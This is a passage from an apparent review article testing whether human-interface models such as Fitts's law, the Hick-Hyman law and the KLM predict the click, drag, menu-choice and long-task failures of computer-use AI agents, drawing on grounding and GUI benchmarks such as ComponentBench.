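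Width affected the error rate more than distance did, although the two contribute equally to movement time. The error rate rose from 12% for 64-pixel targets to 21% at 32 pixels and 31% at 16. Moving the target from 192 to 512 pixels away raised it only from 20% to 24%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The widths covered a larger range than the distances, but each halving of width still raised the error rate about three times as much as each doubling of distance. So even for people, the index of difficulty predicts misses less well than it predicts speed.

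### A scatter model for agents

An agent has no hand whose speed could enter the formula, but its clicks can still scatter. Suppose they fall around the centre of the target in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ pixels. The chance that a click lands within the target's width is then

P(hit) = erf(W / (2√2 × σ))

If an agent's aiming error has a standard deviation of 8 pixels, a 32-pixel-wide target extends two standard deviations to either side of its centre, and the agent hits it 95% of the time. A 16-pixel-wide target extends only one standard deviation to either side, and the hit rate falls to 68%. Height has the same effect, so if the horizontal and vertical errors are independent, the hit rates for square targets of these widths are 91% and 47%.

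The misses almost disappear at 64 pixels, and making the button larger doesn't improve accuracy further. People's accuracy on touchscreens levels off in a similar way. *Skewed Dual Normal Distribution Model* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people hit targets wider than 7.6 or 9 millimetres more than 99% of the time.

Small targets slow people down but make agents miss more often, which gives the task view a real mechanism. In *Normalizing Speed-accuracy Biases in 2D Pointing Tasks*, Yamanaka and MacKenzie (2026) calculate the effective width as 4.133 times the standard deviation (σ) of the clicks. Someone who misses 4% of 32-pixel targets therefore has a σ of 7.7 pixels, close to that of the agent in the example. To keep missing only 4% when the target shrinks to 16 pixels, the person has to reduce σ to 3.9 pixels by slowing down. If the agent's σ stays at 8 pixels, its accuracy falls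 by 27 percentage points.

σ should be measured in the image the model receives, which is often smaller than the screen. Suppose the harness shrinks a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,920 before sending it. A 32-pixel button becomes 16 pixels wide, and if σ is still 8 pixels, the model's hit rate drops from 95% to 68%. Equivalently, the harness doubles the error when it doubles the coordinates to map them back onto the screen. The button is no harder for a person to click. Shrinking can also make a label illegible, which the scatter model leaves out.

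### Small targets in grounding tests

In grounding tests, models are less accurate on small controls. *R-VLM* (Park, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorted screen elements by size and found that SeeClick, an early model for operating screens, was less accurate on the smaller ones. *MedSPOT* (2026) reports the same for medical software, counting an element as small if it covers less than 0.04% of the screen, about a 29-pixel square on a 1,920 × 1,080 display. The result held under three definitions of "small", but the number of small targets ranged from 1 to 1,421, so the comparison with only one small target means little.

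Small controls are often icons with no text, so a model may miss one because it doesn't know what the icon means rather than because the target is small. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test that uses professional software, the model in *GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) located 64.7% of text elements but only 19.6% of icons.

Zooming in separates the effect of a target's size from the effect of its meaning somewhat better, because it enlarges a control without changing its label. Park and colleagues had a model guess where to click, cropped the screenshot around that guess, enlarged the crop and had the model guess again. With no retraining, this raised SeeClick's accuracy on the ScreenSpot benchmark from 53.4% to 61.7%. The gain was largest for desktop icons (30.0% to 47.1%) and smallest for text on phones (78.0% to 79.1%). *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026), which also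 uses several steps instead of a single guess, reports its largest gains on small targets in at least four of five benchmarks.

These gains fit the scatter model, but a crop also removes most of the other controls from view, so part of the improvement could come from having fewer controls to mistake for the target. Zooming fails when the first guess is so far off that the crop leaves out the target. On UGround, a stronger model, zooming added only 1.8 points.

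Tang and colleagues used human click scatter to train a model. Usually, a click inside the target earns a reward of 1 and a click outside it earns 0, however close it is. They replaced this with a reward that falls off from the target's centre, following a normal curve whose standard deviation is half the target's width. For a 32-pixel button, a click 24 pixels to the side of the centre misses but still earns 0.32 from this part of the reward. Another part rewards the model for getting the element's extent right.

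The model trained with a smooth reward whose spread scaled with target size scored 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2, against 87.4% with the best hit-or-miss reward. With the same spread for every element, it scored 87.8%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from measuring error relative to target size, as both Fitts's law and the scatter model do. This is evidence about what helps a model learn to aim, but it does not show that the model's remaining mistakes are normally distributed.

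The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that agents can become more precise by taking longer, as people do. A version that reasoned in writing before answering used about 130 tokens instead of 16 and scored 88.7%, nearly five points lower than the version that answered directly.

### Where the wrong clicks land

In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 161,640 predictions from ten grounding models on five datasets. Depending on the dataset, 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit another control, compared with 23% to 39% expected from random clicks. This suggests that scatter doesn't explain most misses, because scattered clicks would fall just outside the target.

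They also drew a rectangle around each target, three times its width and three times its height. Clicks on other controls outside this rectangle were the largest group of errors for every model on every dataset. For a 32-pixel target, a click outside the rectangle is at least 48 pixels from the target's center, or six standard deviations if σ is 8, so scatter of that size would almost never produce such a miss. Where at least two models failed on an example, they agreed on a wrong control in 55% to 79% of cases, depending on the dataset. Random aiming errors would not produce this much agreement, so the models must have been aiming at the wrong control.

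Scatter still has a part, since errors were densest close to the target even though more of them fell farther away. A simple repair is to add a second quantity, q, for the chance that the agent picks the wrong control before it aims:

P(hit) = (1 − q) × erf(W / (2√2 × σ))

If q is 10% and σ is 8 pixels, the agent hits a 16-pixel target 61% of the time, a 32-pixel one 86% and a 64-pixel one 90%. The rate never exceeds 90%, however large the target. An analyst would have to fit both q and σ for each agent, and q presumably depends on how alike the controls look, which Fitts's law does not account for. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce q directly by training a model to prefer the target over the controls that other models had wrongly chosen. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 66.0%.

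All ten models were small, most with seven or eight billion parameters. A leading agent probably has a lower q and a lower σ, and the balance between them may differ.

### Drags

A drag needs a correct start point and a correct end point. If an agent hits each point 68% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 46% of its drags. Agents need to drag fairly often. *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) found at least one drag in the successful attempts at 50 of OSWorld's 361 tasks and 96 of AndroidWorld's 116. AndroidWorld is a phone benchmark where opening an app usually takes a swipe.

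Their benchmark has agents highlight text, select spreadsheet cells, resize or rotate objects and move sliders. The leading models they tested all scored below 30%. Aiming error could explain some of these failures. A slider task counts as correct only if the agent drops the handle inside a 10-pixel square, and an agent with a scatter of 8 pixels would succeed 22% of the time even if it always grabbed the handle.

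But a drag is harder than two clicks. In *See, Plan, Snap*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Scratch, a children's programming environment in which users snap coloured blocks together. The best agent solved 78.3% of the tasks when it could issue commands such as "connect these blocks", but the best result with mouse and keyboard was 14.5%. In a separate test of single drags, the agents were given the correct starting point, which should have made the task no harder than one click. They still found the right place to drop the block only about 23% to 32% of the time, although the best score on a quiz about what the screen showed was 90.5%. A person can see where a block will attach while dragging it, but a still image may not show this.

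People correct a drag as they go, for example by watching the number beside a slider and letting go when it is right. *ShowUI-π* (2025) argues that agents need the same continuous feedback and that most benchmarks leave it out by reducing a drag to a start and an end. According to *Beyond Clicking* (2026), some agents issue the whole drag as a single command with four numbers, while others go to the starting point and then give the end point as a separate action. The first kind of agent has to choose the end point before anything has moved.

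Some agents fail at drag tasks because they don't recognise that a drag is needed, and target width would not predict these failures. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) cites a result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, which recognised only 5% of drag tasks as needing a drag and completed 2.6%.

### ComponentBench

The studies so far mostly test one action at a time. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whole interactions with 97 kinds of web control, from buttons and sliders to date pickers and text editors. It has 30 tasks for each kind, 2,910 in all. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task specifications, Claude Code turned them into working web pages, and a person did every task twice. The shorter of the two recordings averaged 2.7 steps, and the mean time was 4.8 seconds.

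One of the harder tasks shows three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter Invoices to show late payments in euros and then click that table's Apply button. A program checks the final state of the page, so the agent fails if it sets the right filters but never applies them.

The agents worked in four observation and action spaces: plain screenshots with coordinates (pixel control), marked screenshots, accessibility trees, and Browser-Use. Browser-Use is a separate framework that also supplies the page's underlying structure and allows up to four actions per turn. Each attempt could run for up to 20 steps.

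Six of the seven models ran in all four spaces. Their average success rate was 68% with pixel control, 74% with marks, 81% with the tree and 87% with Browser-Use. GPT-5 mini fell from 83.1% with the tree to 48.9% with pixel control on the same tasks, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better with pixel control (83.8%) than with the tree (81.5%), so the effect of having to aim depends on the model. The seventh model, the small UI-TARS-1.5-7B, used only pixel control and passed 12.6% of tasks.

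GPT-5.2 Pro rated each task on seven axes of difficulty before the pages were built. The table shows how each axis correlates with the failure rate.

| Axis of difficulty | Pixel control | Accessibility tree | Browser-Use | All spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision required | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Target acquisition | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Density and competing choices | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
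| How the control gives feedback | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Depth and layering | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| How visible the meaning is | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Telling similar items apart | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

(The paper's running text gives 0.41 for depth with pixel control, but that is the figure for precision. Its table has 0.29.)

Precision is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.44, which explains about a fifth of the variance. Target acquisition, the axis closest to Fitts's law, explains 13% with pixel control and 3% with the accessibility tree. The human-limits view predicts roughly this drop, but part of it may occur simply because agents fail less often without pixel control, which leaves less variation to explain.

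Precision holds up better when the agent can name elements. A likely reason is that naming a slider does not set it to 42%.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the human formulas than they appear. GPT-5.2 Pro rated what would make each task hard, and its ratings may well reflect information about what agents tend to get wrong. The precision axis may also mostly identify tasks that use certain controls. Every task with a window splitter, the thin bar between two panes, received the highest precision rating, so the correlation could arise because splitters and sliders are hard for agents for whatever reason.

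Chance also limits how strong the correlations can be. Guan and colleagues ran some models twice on a subset of 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini with pixel control passed 52.5% of them both times, but 17% of the tasks switched between pass and fail, which no rating made in advance could have predicted.

### Clutter and crowding

Fitts's law describes a target on an otherwise empty screen, but real pages contain many other elements. In ComponentBench, medium clutter lowered the average success rate by 14.3 points with pixel control, but by only 0.2 with the accessibility tree and 0.8 with Browser-Use. Compact spacing lowered it by 13.6 points with pixel control and 4.5 with the accessibility tree.

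On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 passed more tasks with pixel control (86.1%) than with the tree (81.6%). With medium clutter, it passed fewer with pixel control (72.6%) than with the tree (82.3%). A scale based on the target's own width would give the same button the same score on both kinds of page.

GPT-5.2 Pro had instructions to use clutter and tight spacing to make the benchmark's harder tasks difficult, so cluttered pages may have been hard in other ways too. In the tree results, however, agents that could name the element had little trouble with the same tasks, which suggests that the difficulty was in finding and hitting targets on a busy screen.

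### What went wrong in the failed attempts

Guan and colleagues used a rule-based program to classify 8,864 failed attempts by five models, and GPT-5.4 to classify the 2,752 failures of one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Cause of failure | Rule-based program, % | GPT-5.4's labels, % |
|---|---|---|
| Could not set a continuous value | 20.2 | No such category |
| Lost a temporary state, such as an open menu | 19.9 | 15.0 |
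| Did not confirm or apply the change | 11.6 | 20.0 |
| Missed the target or used the wrong copy of it | 11.2 | 31.6 |
| Repeated itself without progress | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Did not know how the control works | 9.6 | 24.1 |
| Could not carry out a drag | 4.3 | No such category |
| Entered the wrong value | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Other or unclear | 8.4 | 0.3 |

The category that a pointing model might predict accounts for between 11% and 32% of failures, and it includes cases where the agent aimed accurately at the wrong copy of a control. Adding the failed drags and the continuous values brings the program's figure to 36%. The program's labels depend partly on the task, because it first guesses from the type of control (a failed slider task probably failed on the value) and changes the guess only if the recorded actions indicate a different cause.

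In one recorded failure, GPT-5.4 mini had to set a continuous value by dragging a load meter to 42%. It found the right meter at once, but the bar was about 100 pixels long, so each pixel changed the value by about one percentage point. An 8-pixel aiming error would rarely miss a 32-pixel button, but here it would put the value off by about 8 points. The agent made smaller and smaller adjustments and ran out of steps at about 28%.

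In another attempt, GPT-5 mini tried to drag the role "Editor" from one list to another but picked up "Admin", one row above. This is the kind of slip that Fitts's law and the scatter model describe. GPT-5.4 mini failed at a third task, reordering cards on a board, without making a single drag. It misread the reference picture and concluded at each of the 20 steps that the cards were already in order.

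### Easy for people, hard for agents

On nine of the 97 controls, people need two steps or fewer on average, but agents pass fewer than 60% of the tasks. The success rates below are averages over six models and all four spaces.

| Control | Agent success, % | Human steps |
|---|---|---|
| Resizable table columns | 24.4 | 1.7 |
| Window splitter | 38.3 | 1.3 |
| Slider with two handles | 39.9 | 1.9 |
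| Meter | 46.5 | 1.6 |
| Transparency slider | 50.0 | 1.5 |
| Dragging cards on a board | 52.1 | 1.4 |
| The browser's built-in drop-down list | 53.1 | 1.4 |
| Dragging between two lists | 56.9 | 1.7 |
| Reordering a list by dragging | 57.5 | 2 or fewer |

These are difficulty inversions, and the KLM would not predict any of them. With Kieras's values, a single drag consists of two pointing movements, a press and a release, which take 2.4 seconds in total before any mental operators are added, so the KLM would rank it among the easiest tasks in the benchmark. Agents pass 48.9% of the tasks that use a picker for a range of dates and times, which takes people 10.5 steps. They pass about the same share of the tasks that use a transparency slider, which takes people 1.5 steps.

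Fitts's law predicts these failures a little better than the KLM does, because the edge of a table column or the bar of a splitter may be only a few pixels wide and so has a high index of difficulty. It does not predict failures on the drop-down list, which is large and needs no dragging. Guan and colleagues describe the inverted controls as spatial, but the drop-down list is not. Agents may fail on it because the browser draws the opened list itself, outside the page, where an automated screenshot may not capture it.

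Being able to name elements helps with some drags but not others. In the task family that includes boards, lists and table columns, agents passed 72% of tasks with the accessibility tree and 57% with pixel control. On sliders and other continuous controls, they passed 54% and 56%, respectively. This may be because an agent can name both ends of a drag from one list to another, but a position partway along a slider has no name. Marked screenshots don't fit this pattern, since agents that used them could also name elements but passed only 32% of the board, list and table family. Perhaps the empty places where items should be dropped had no number.

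Guan and colleagues found controls that were easy for people and hard for agents, but none that were hard for people and easy for agents. This counts somewhat against the idea that human limits are the main source of human difficulty. But 97.8% of the tasks take a person ten steps or fewer, so the benchmark hardly tests the long, repetitive work where people might do worse.

The models are also older than today's leading agents. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 65.4% of a separate set of 912 harder tasks, the best result among the three models tested with pixel control. Its harness resized each screenshot from 1,280 × 720 pixels to 1,024 × 768, the size Anthropic recommends, which made every control a fifth narrower. If clicks had a scatter of 8 pixels, this narrowing alone would cut the hit rate for a 16-pixel-wide target from 68% to 58%.

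### Distance

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have varied only the distance between pointer and target and counted an agent's misses. In ComponentBench's main harness, that distance seems certain to have no effect, because the screenshots show no cursor and the model cannot see where the pointer is.

Target distance could affect agents that steer a cursor to the target. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* describes GUI-Cursor, an agent that moves a cursor across the screen and checks its position before clicking. The simulated user in *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* also steers a cursor, and it follows Fitts's law. GUI-Cursor might need more moves to reach a distant target, which would give it more chances to go wrong, but this is a guess.

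Guan and colleagues have already collected much of the data needed for a first test. They replayed the human recordings in a browser and measured 24 features of each task, including the size of the smallest target, the space around it and a Fitts-style score for how hard it is to hit. But their main tables give correlations only for GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings. They don't report whether the measured Fitts score predicts failure, or whether it does so better than target size alone. The data and the agents' runs are public, so anyone could test this.

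A new experiment would answer this more clearly if it kept the button in place and varied where the pointer starts, because moving the button also changes what surrounds it. The cursor should be visible in half the runs and hidden in the other half.

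## Does the number of options predict wrong choices?

In text-based tests, language models choose wrongly more often as the list of options grows, and the error rate follows a fairly simple curve. Nobody appears to have checked whether the same curve holds for menus and toolbars on a real screen.

The Hick-Hyman law predicts how long people take to choose from a given number of options. It can't predict wrong choices as it stands, because people can take longer over a long list and still choose correctly. To apply the law to agents, an analyst has to replace time with accuracy as the outcome. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, does this for models that pick from a list of skills (stored instructions for particular jobs). Li also cites a 1988 paper by Langdon Longstreth, which found that the human law stops holding beyond about eight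 options, so it may not apply to long menus even for people.

*Interactive Inference* points out that the law depends only on the options' probabilities. A menu of Cut, Print and Zoom therefore gets the same score as a menu of Save, Save As and Save a Copy if users pick the items equally often.

### The option-count law

The most careful test of how the number of options affects accuracy comes from *Rigel-Ladon*, a November 2026 report by three Intel researchers. They studied Laya, a small neural network that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability in a single pass. A typical question asks which of 12 topics a customer's message is about, such as login, shipping or refund. To go from six options to seven, the researchers kept the original six and added one, so nothing else about the question changed.

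They found that accuracy followed this formula:

logit(accuracy) = a − c × log(K − 1)

K is the number of options, so K − 1 is the number of wrong ones. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones). The value of c would be 1 if every wrong option were equally tempting, and 0 if extra options had no effect on accuracy. Across two versions of Laya and four sets of questions, c was between 0.68 and 0.88, presumably because a few tempting options cause most of the errors.

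Suppose a model is right 98% of the time with two options and c is 0.75. The odds of a right choice are 49 to 1, and since ln 1 is zero, a is ln 49, or 3.89. With 12 options, the formula subtracts 0.75 × ln 11 = 1.80, which leaves log-odds of 2.09, or 89% accuracy. With 24 options, it subtracts 0.75 × ln 23 = 2.35, which leaves 1.54, or 82%.

Like the Hick-Hyman law, the formula uses the logarithm of the number of options, but errors grow faster than human choice times do. Each doubling of the list adds a fixed amount of time to a person's choice, whereas each doubling of the number of wrong options multiplies Laya's odds of an error by about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.75). In the example, going from two options to 12 raises the information in the choice from 1 bit to 3.6 bits and the error rate from 2% to 11%.

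The researchers fitted the formula and two simpler rules on questions with up to six options, then used each to predict accuracy on longer lists. The table shows how far off the predictions were on average.

| Rule | Error at 7 to 12 options, points | Error at 16 to 24 options, points |
|---|---|---|
| Option-count law, c fitted | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy falls in a straight line with log K | 1.6 | 6.7 |
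| Option-count law, c fixed at 1 | 3.1 | 7.3 |

The middle row is the most literal version of Hick-Hyman, with accuracy in place of time, and it predicts poorly for long lists. The option-count law also held for a new set of questions, which were requests to a personnel department. The researchers took c from the customer-message questions, measured only two-option accuracy on the new set, and predicted accuracy at every other list length to within 0.3 points for one version of Laya and 0.7 for the other.

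The law failed on a pool of 35 labels that combined five sets of questions. Fitted to results with two and four options, it predicted 50% and 69% accuracy for the two versions at 35 options, but they scored 42% and 54%.

This evidence comes from one small text classifier tested on short English messages that another AI model wrote and labelled. The researchers treat the value of c as specific to Laya and these questions.

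### Larger models and longer lists

Lin, Seth and colleagues (*Overwhelmed by Choice*, 2026) tested general language models on lists of 5 to 160 options with one right answer. In one task the options were passages of text that might help answer a question, and in another they were medical diagnoses. Accuracy fell as the lists grew in every model family they tried.

They did not fit the option-count law, but their figures allow a rough check. The last column below gives the value of c for which the law would predict the second accuracy from the first.

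| Model and task | Accuracy with 5 options, % | Accuracy with 160 options, % | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, passages | 99.3 | 91.2 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passages | 95.3 | 62.2 | 0.68 |
| Phi-4-mini, passages | 88.0 | 28.7 | 0.79 |
| Phi-4-mini, diagnoses | 85.0 | 9.0 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.4, diagnoses | 98.5 | 77.5 | 0.80 |

Four of the five values fall inside Laya's range, which is a little surprising because these models are much larger and work quite differently. Two points always determine a slope, so the values prove little on their own. However, Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on longer lists. Continuing its curve gives 66% at 320 options and 53% at 640. The model scored 68% and 49%, reasonably close to what the law predicts, though this is a small test.

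Li's results look at first like a counterexample. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from lists of up to 20, but only about 20% of the time from a list of 200. Li calls this a phase transition, a sudden collapse past some capacity, and fits the formula

accuracy = α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy on short lists and κ is the list length at which accuracy has halved. But α is close to 1 for both models, and if it is exactly 1, taking the logit of both sides gives −γ × log(n/κ). That is the option-count law with γ in place of c and n in place of K − 1. The fitted values of γ are 1.72 and 1.56, about twice Laya's c. The two studies therefore agree on the shape of the curve and disagree about how steep it is.

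A longer list also makes a longer prompt, which could itself hurt accuracy. To test this, Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompts without changing the options. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points on the passages and fell by an average of 6.5 points on the diagnoses, the largest average fall among the three models tested. Prompt length alone seems to explain only a small part of the decline, although the added text was at most about half as long as the prompts with 160 options.

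Lin and colleagues had two small models reason step by step, criticise their own answers or compare the options in pairs. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but none stopped it from falling as the lists grew.

### Similar rivals

Similarity between skills probably explains much of the steepness of Li's curve. Li drew the skills at random from a pool of 200 that contained many related ones, so longer lists also held more near-copies of the right answer.

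A second experiment separated the two effects. Both models chose correctly every time from a list of 20 clearly different skills. Li then kept the list at 20 but made half of the skills close competitors of the other half. For example, a skill described as "Add all numbers together" might be paired with one that computes the mean. Accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, although the number of options, and therefore the Hick-Hyman score, was the same for both lists.

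Laya's errors also depended on which wrong answers were present. The Intel researchers asked it to choose between the right answer and each wrong answer separately. The strength of the strongest wrong answer predicted errors on the full list better than the number of wrong answers that beat the right one. On the 35-label pool, the fine-tuned version of Laya scored 80% on customer-message topics and 30% on questions about sentiment. The number of options could not predict this difference because it was the same for both.

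Lin and colleagues measured how much higher the right answer scored than the strongest wrong one. This margin shrank as the lists grew, and for some models it became negative. They attribute this mainly to falling confidence in the right answer, because the wrong options' scores stayed fairly steady. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because a stronger wrong option would also lower the right answer's score. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1. In a separate check, they found that the strongest wrong option did become more probable, which is consistent with a longer list being more likely to contain a tempting one.

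Similar labels affect people as well as models: they slow people down, which the Hick-Hyman formula leaves out. *ATIM* (2026), a model of how long operators take to act in digital nuclear control rooms, includes both the number of elements on the display and the share of element pairs with similar names. A newer human model might therefore predict agents' errors better than Hick-Hyman does, though ATIM predicts time and nobody seems to have tried it on agents.

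### The pull of early options

The Hick-Hyman law also omits the effect of an option's position in the list. With 160 diagnoses to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B took 81% of its answers from the first fifth of the list, and Qwen3-30B took 46%. The right answers were spread evenly, so an unbiased model would have taken about 20% from there. Numbering the options in reverse did not remove the effect, so the models were not just favouring low numbers.

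Lin and colleagues then inserted the right answer at different points in a fixed list of wrong ones. The later the right answer appeared, the less often it replaced the wrong option that the model had preferred when the right answer was missing. If this carries over to menus, an agent would be more likely to overlook Export at the bottom of a long File menu than New at the top.

The evidence from Laya is weaker, because the Intel researchers' planned test found a position effect in only one of six cases. A later analysis suggested that accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points from the first position to the last on two of the three sets of questions. Order still mattered for individual questions. Over 24 random orderings of 12 options, the released version got 31% of the questions right in some orders and wrong in others.

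### Splitting a long list

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model picks one option from each of several small groups, then repeats this with the winners until one is left. In the second, it picks an option from the full list in each of several random orders, then makes a final choice among its picks. They report that both methods added roughly 20 points at 160 options on passages and diagnoses.

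In a more detailed comparison on the passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.5% with a single attempt, 71.0% with splitting and 76.5% with shuffling. Splitting needed 42 calls to the model per question, while shuffling needed about six. However, when Lin and colleagues repeated the shuffling with five random seeds, they reported an average of 54.4% for what appears to be the same model, task and list length. That is hard to reconcile with 76.5%, so the size of the gain from shuffling is uncertain.

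Splitting the options into groups can also cause errors, because if the model drops the right answer in an early round, it can't recover it later. Groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than smaller ones. Larger groups require fewer rounds, so the model has fewer chances to drop the right answer.

Li also found that choosing a category first helped when there were 60 or more skills. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, but GPT-4o's only from about 63% to 72%. Some of the original errors may have been harmless, because the competing skills included near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total". For Laya, narrowing the list to a few candidates and asking again gave no reliable improvement.

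### Deep menus or broad ones?

A designer can put 64 commands in one menu or split them into eight menus of eight. If every command is equally likely, choosing one takes 6 bits of information in either design under the Hick-Hyman law, either in a single choice or in two choices of 3 bits each. The two-level design takes longer only because the person has to start a second choice and click again. Menus for people seldom have as many as 64 items, and Li cites research that found four to eight items per level to be best.

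The option-count law gives deeper menus a much larger advantage. With 98% accuracy on two options and c = 0.75, an agent would reach the right item about 69% of the time with a single menu of 64, 85% with two levels of eight (0.919 × 0.919), and 87% with three levels of four. This assumes that its errors at each level are independent and that it can't go back after opening the wrong menu.

The calculation also assumes that category names are as clear as command names, and they often aren't. For example, someone who wants to change a slide's background has to guess that the command is under Design. If the agent's two-option accuracy on the category names falls below about 93%, the single menu of 64 becomes the better choice. The choice of menu hardly matters for a very strong agent. One that is right 99.9% of the time with two options would be right about 98% of the time with the single menu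 and 99% with two levels.

The best evidence from real software suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues built a software layer that handles menu navigation in Microsoft Office, and an existing agent succeeded far more often with it. They argue that each extra menu level gives a model another chance to fail. But the layer also replaced scrolling and dragging, which agents find hard for other reasons, so designers can't tell from the gain how much menu depth alone lowers the success rate.

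Wang and colleagues' layer also gives the model a condensed description of Office's controls instead of one flat list, and lets it request more detail. Office has more than 5,000 controls, too many to describe in full at a reasonable cost. What some controls do also depends on the menu used to reach them. In Word, the same colour swatch can change the colour of the text, its outline or its underline.

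The two results are compatible if grouping a long list helps a model choose but clicking through the groups makes it fail. An interface for agents could then show commands in labelled groups and let the agent pick any of them in one step. No published work appears to have compared that design with an ordinary menu while holding everything else constant.

### Tool lists

Researchers have tested recent agents more on tool lists than on menus. A tool is a function that the agent calls by name, so choosing one is like choosing a menu item, except that the agent doesn't have to find it on screen or click it.

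*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test, with 21 combinations of model and settings. The agents worked on synthetic accounting, email, file and calendar tasks. Raising the number of visible tools from 8 to 128 lowered the success rate by 17.5 points. The drop was 12.3 points if the list shrank to the relevant tools after the agent's first correct call.

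Most of that loss came from a limit on response length rather than from choosing the wrong tool. The harness cut off any response longer than 1,024 tokens, and with a long list some models reached that limit before calling a tool. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six combinations most affected, the loss fell from 43.7 points to 2.7. In the eight combinations that never reached the limit, the longer list changed success by less than 3 points in either direction. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points even though it rarely reached the limit, so a long list can also reduce success in other ways.

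The option-count law with c = 0.75 predicts that going from 8 options to 128 multiplies the odds of a wrong choice by about nine. An agent that chose wrongly 1% of the time with 8 options would do so about 8% of the time with 128, and one that started at 0.1% would stay under 1%. The small losses are consistent with the law if these agents almost never chose wrongly from eight tools, which is plausible because each request contained a code that identified the right tools.

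Other studies find modest effects. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) reports a slight overall decline as the number of candidate tools grows. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time when a program adjusted the list's length for each request, and 87.1% when the list always had five tools. The gap was wider, 76.8% versus 60.9%, on requests where the right tool was in the list but not at the top.

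More options can also help. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave computer-use agents a library of 158 tools in addition to clicking and typing. They report that agents struggled to pick the right tool from a full list, yet Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate rose from 40.1% to 43.3%. Some of the tools were shortcuts, such as one that installed a code editor extension in a single call instead of at least four steps on screen. The Hick-Hyman law doesn't account for this benefit, because it predicts only that added options make choosing slower.

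### From text to screens

On a screen, the agent also has to find the options, and some may be hidden or out of view. *WinDeskGround* (2026) varied the number of open windows and found that three grounding models stayed between 70% and 80% accuracy with as many as 12 open. The paper suggests this was because the extra windows lay behind the target. When windows covered part of the target, accuracy dropped steeply. A count of everything on the screen would therefore include background clutter that the models could apparently ignore.

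Crowding within a window seems to matter more, at least for agents that aim at pixels, as the ComponentBench results on clutter showed. In *SEE* (2026), agents using phone screens filled with similar or identical elements often chose the right type of action but tapped a neighbouring element. However, some of those screens had more than one acceptable answer, and the paper did not vary the number of elements while keeping the target the same.

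The findings on text options therefore remain untested on screens. No published study appears to have added items to a real menu or toolbar, kept the target and its label fixed, and counted how often a 2026 agent chose the wrong item. The experiment would not be difficult. The word processor that Liu and colleagues built to test design rules has 63 functions, close to the 64 in the example above. An experimenter could put them in one menu or eight, vary how similar the labels are, and shuffle the order between attempts.

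## Do longer and more laborious tasks fail more often?

Agents usually fail more often on tasks that take people more steps. In three benchmarks that group tasks by human step count, success rates were lowest for the longest tasks. But longer tasks also tend to involve more applications, more to remember and tighter time limits, and success rates vary widely among tasks of the same length.

### The simplest forecast

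If a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, its chance of completing the task is

success = p^n

An agent that is right 80% of the time at each step completes a five-step task 33% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even at 99% per step, the chance of a run without errors falls below 50% at 69 steps.

The formula can convert a KLM total into a predicted success rate. If each round of thinking, pointing and clicking takes a person 2.65 seconds, a one-minute task has about 23 rounds, and an agent with p = 98% should complete it 63% of the time. Doubling the human time squares the success rate, so the agent should complete a two-minute task 40% of the time. The formula would probably need a second constant for failures unrelated to length, such as misunderstanding the request.

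The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that an error at one step doesn't affect the next, and that a single error ruins the task. The last assumption is often wrong, because an agent can notice a wrong click and undo it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a model in which a run may pick up an error at any step, and may later recover from it or fail for good. Suppose that at each step, the chance of a new error is 3% and the chance that an existing error becomes fatal is 5%. An agent that never recovers has about an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing for good. If it has a 50% chance of recovering at each step and the same error rate, the chance rises to about 77%.

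Agents can also complete more long tasks than the formula predicts if their accuracy varies between tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right in half of its tasks and 90% in the other half. Its average is 94.5%, which predicts 32% success on 20-step tasks. It would actually complete 47% of them, because it would succeed on 82% of the tasks in the first group and 12% in the second.

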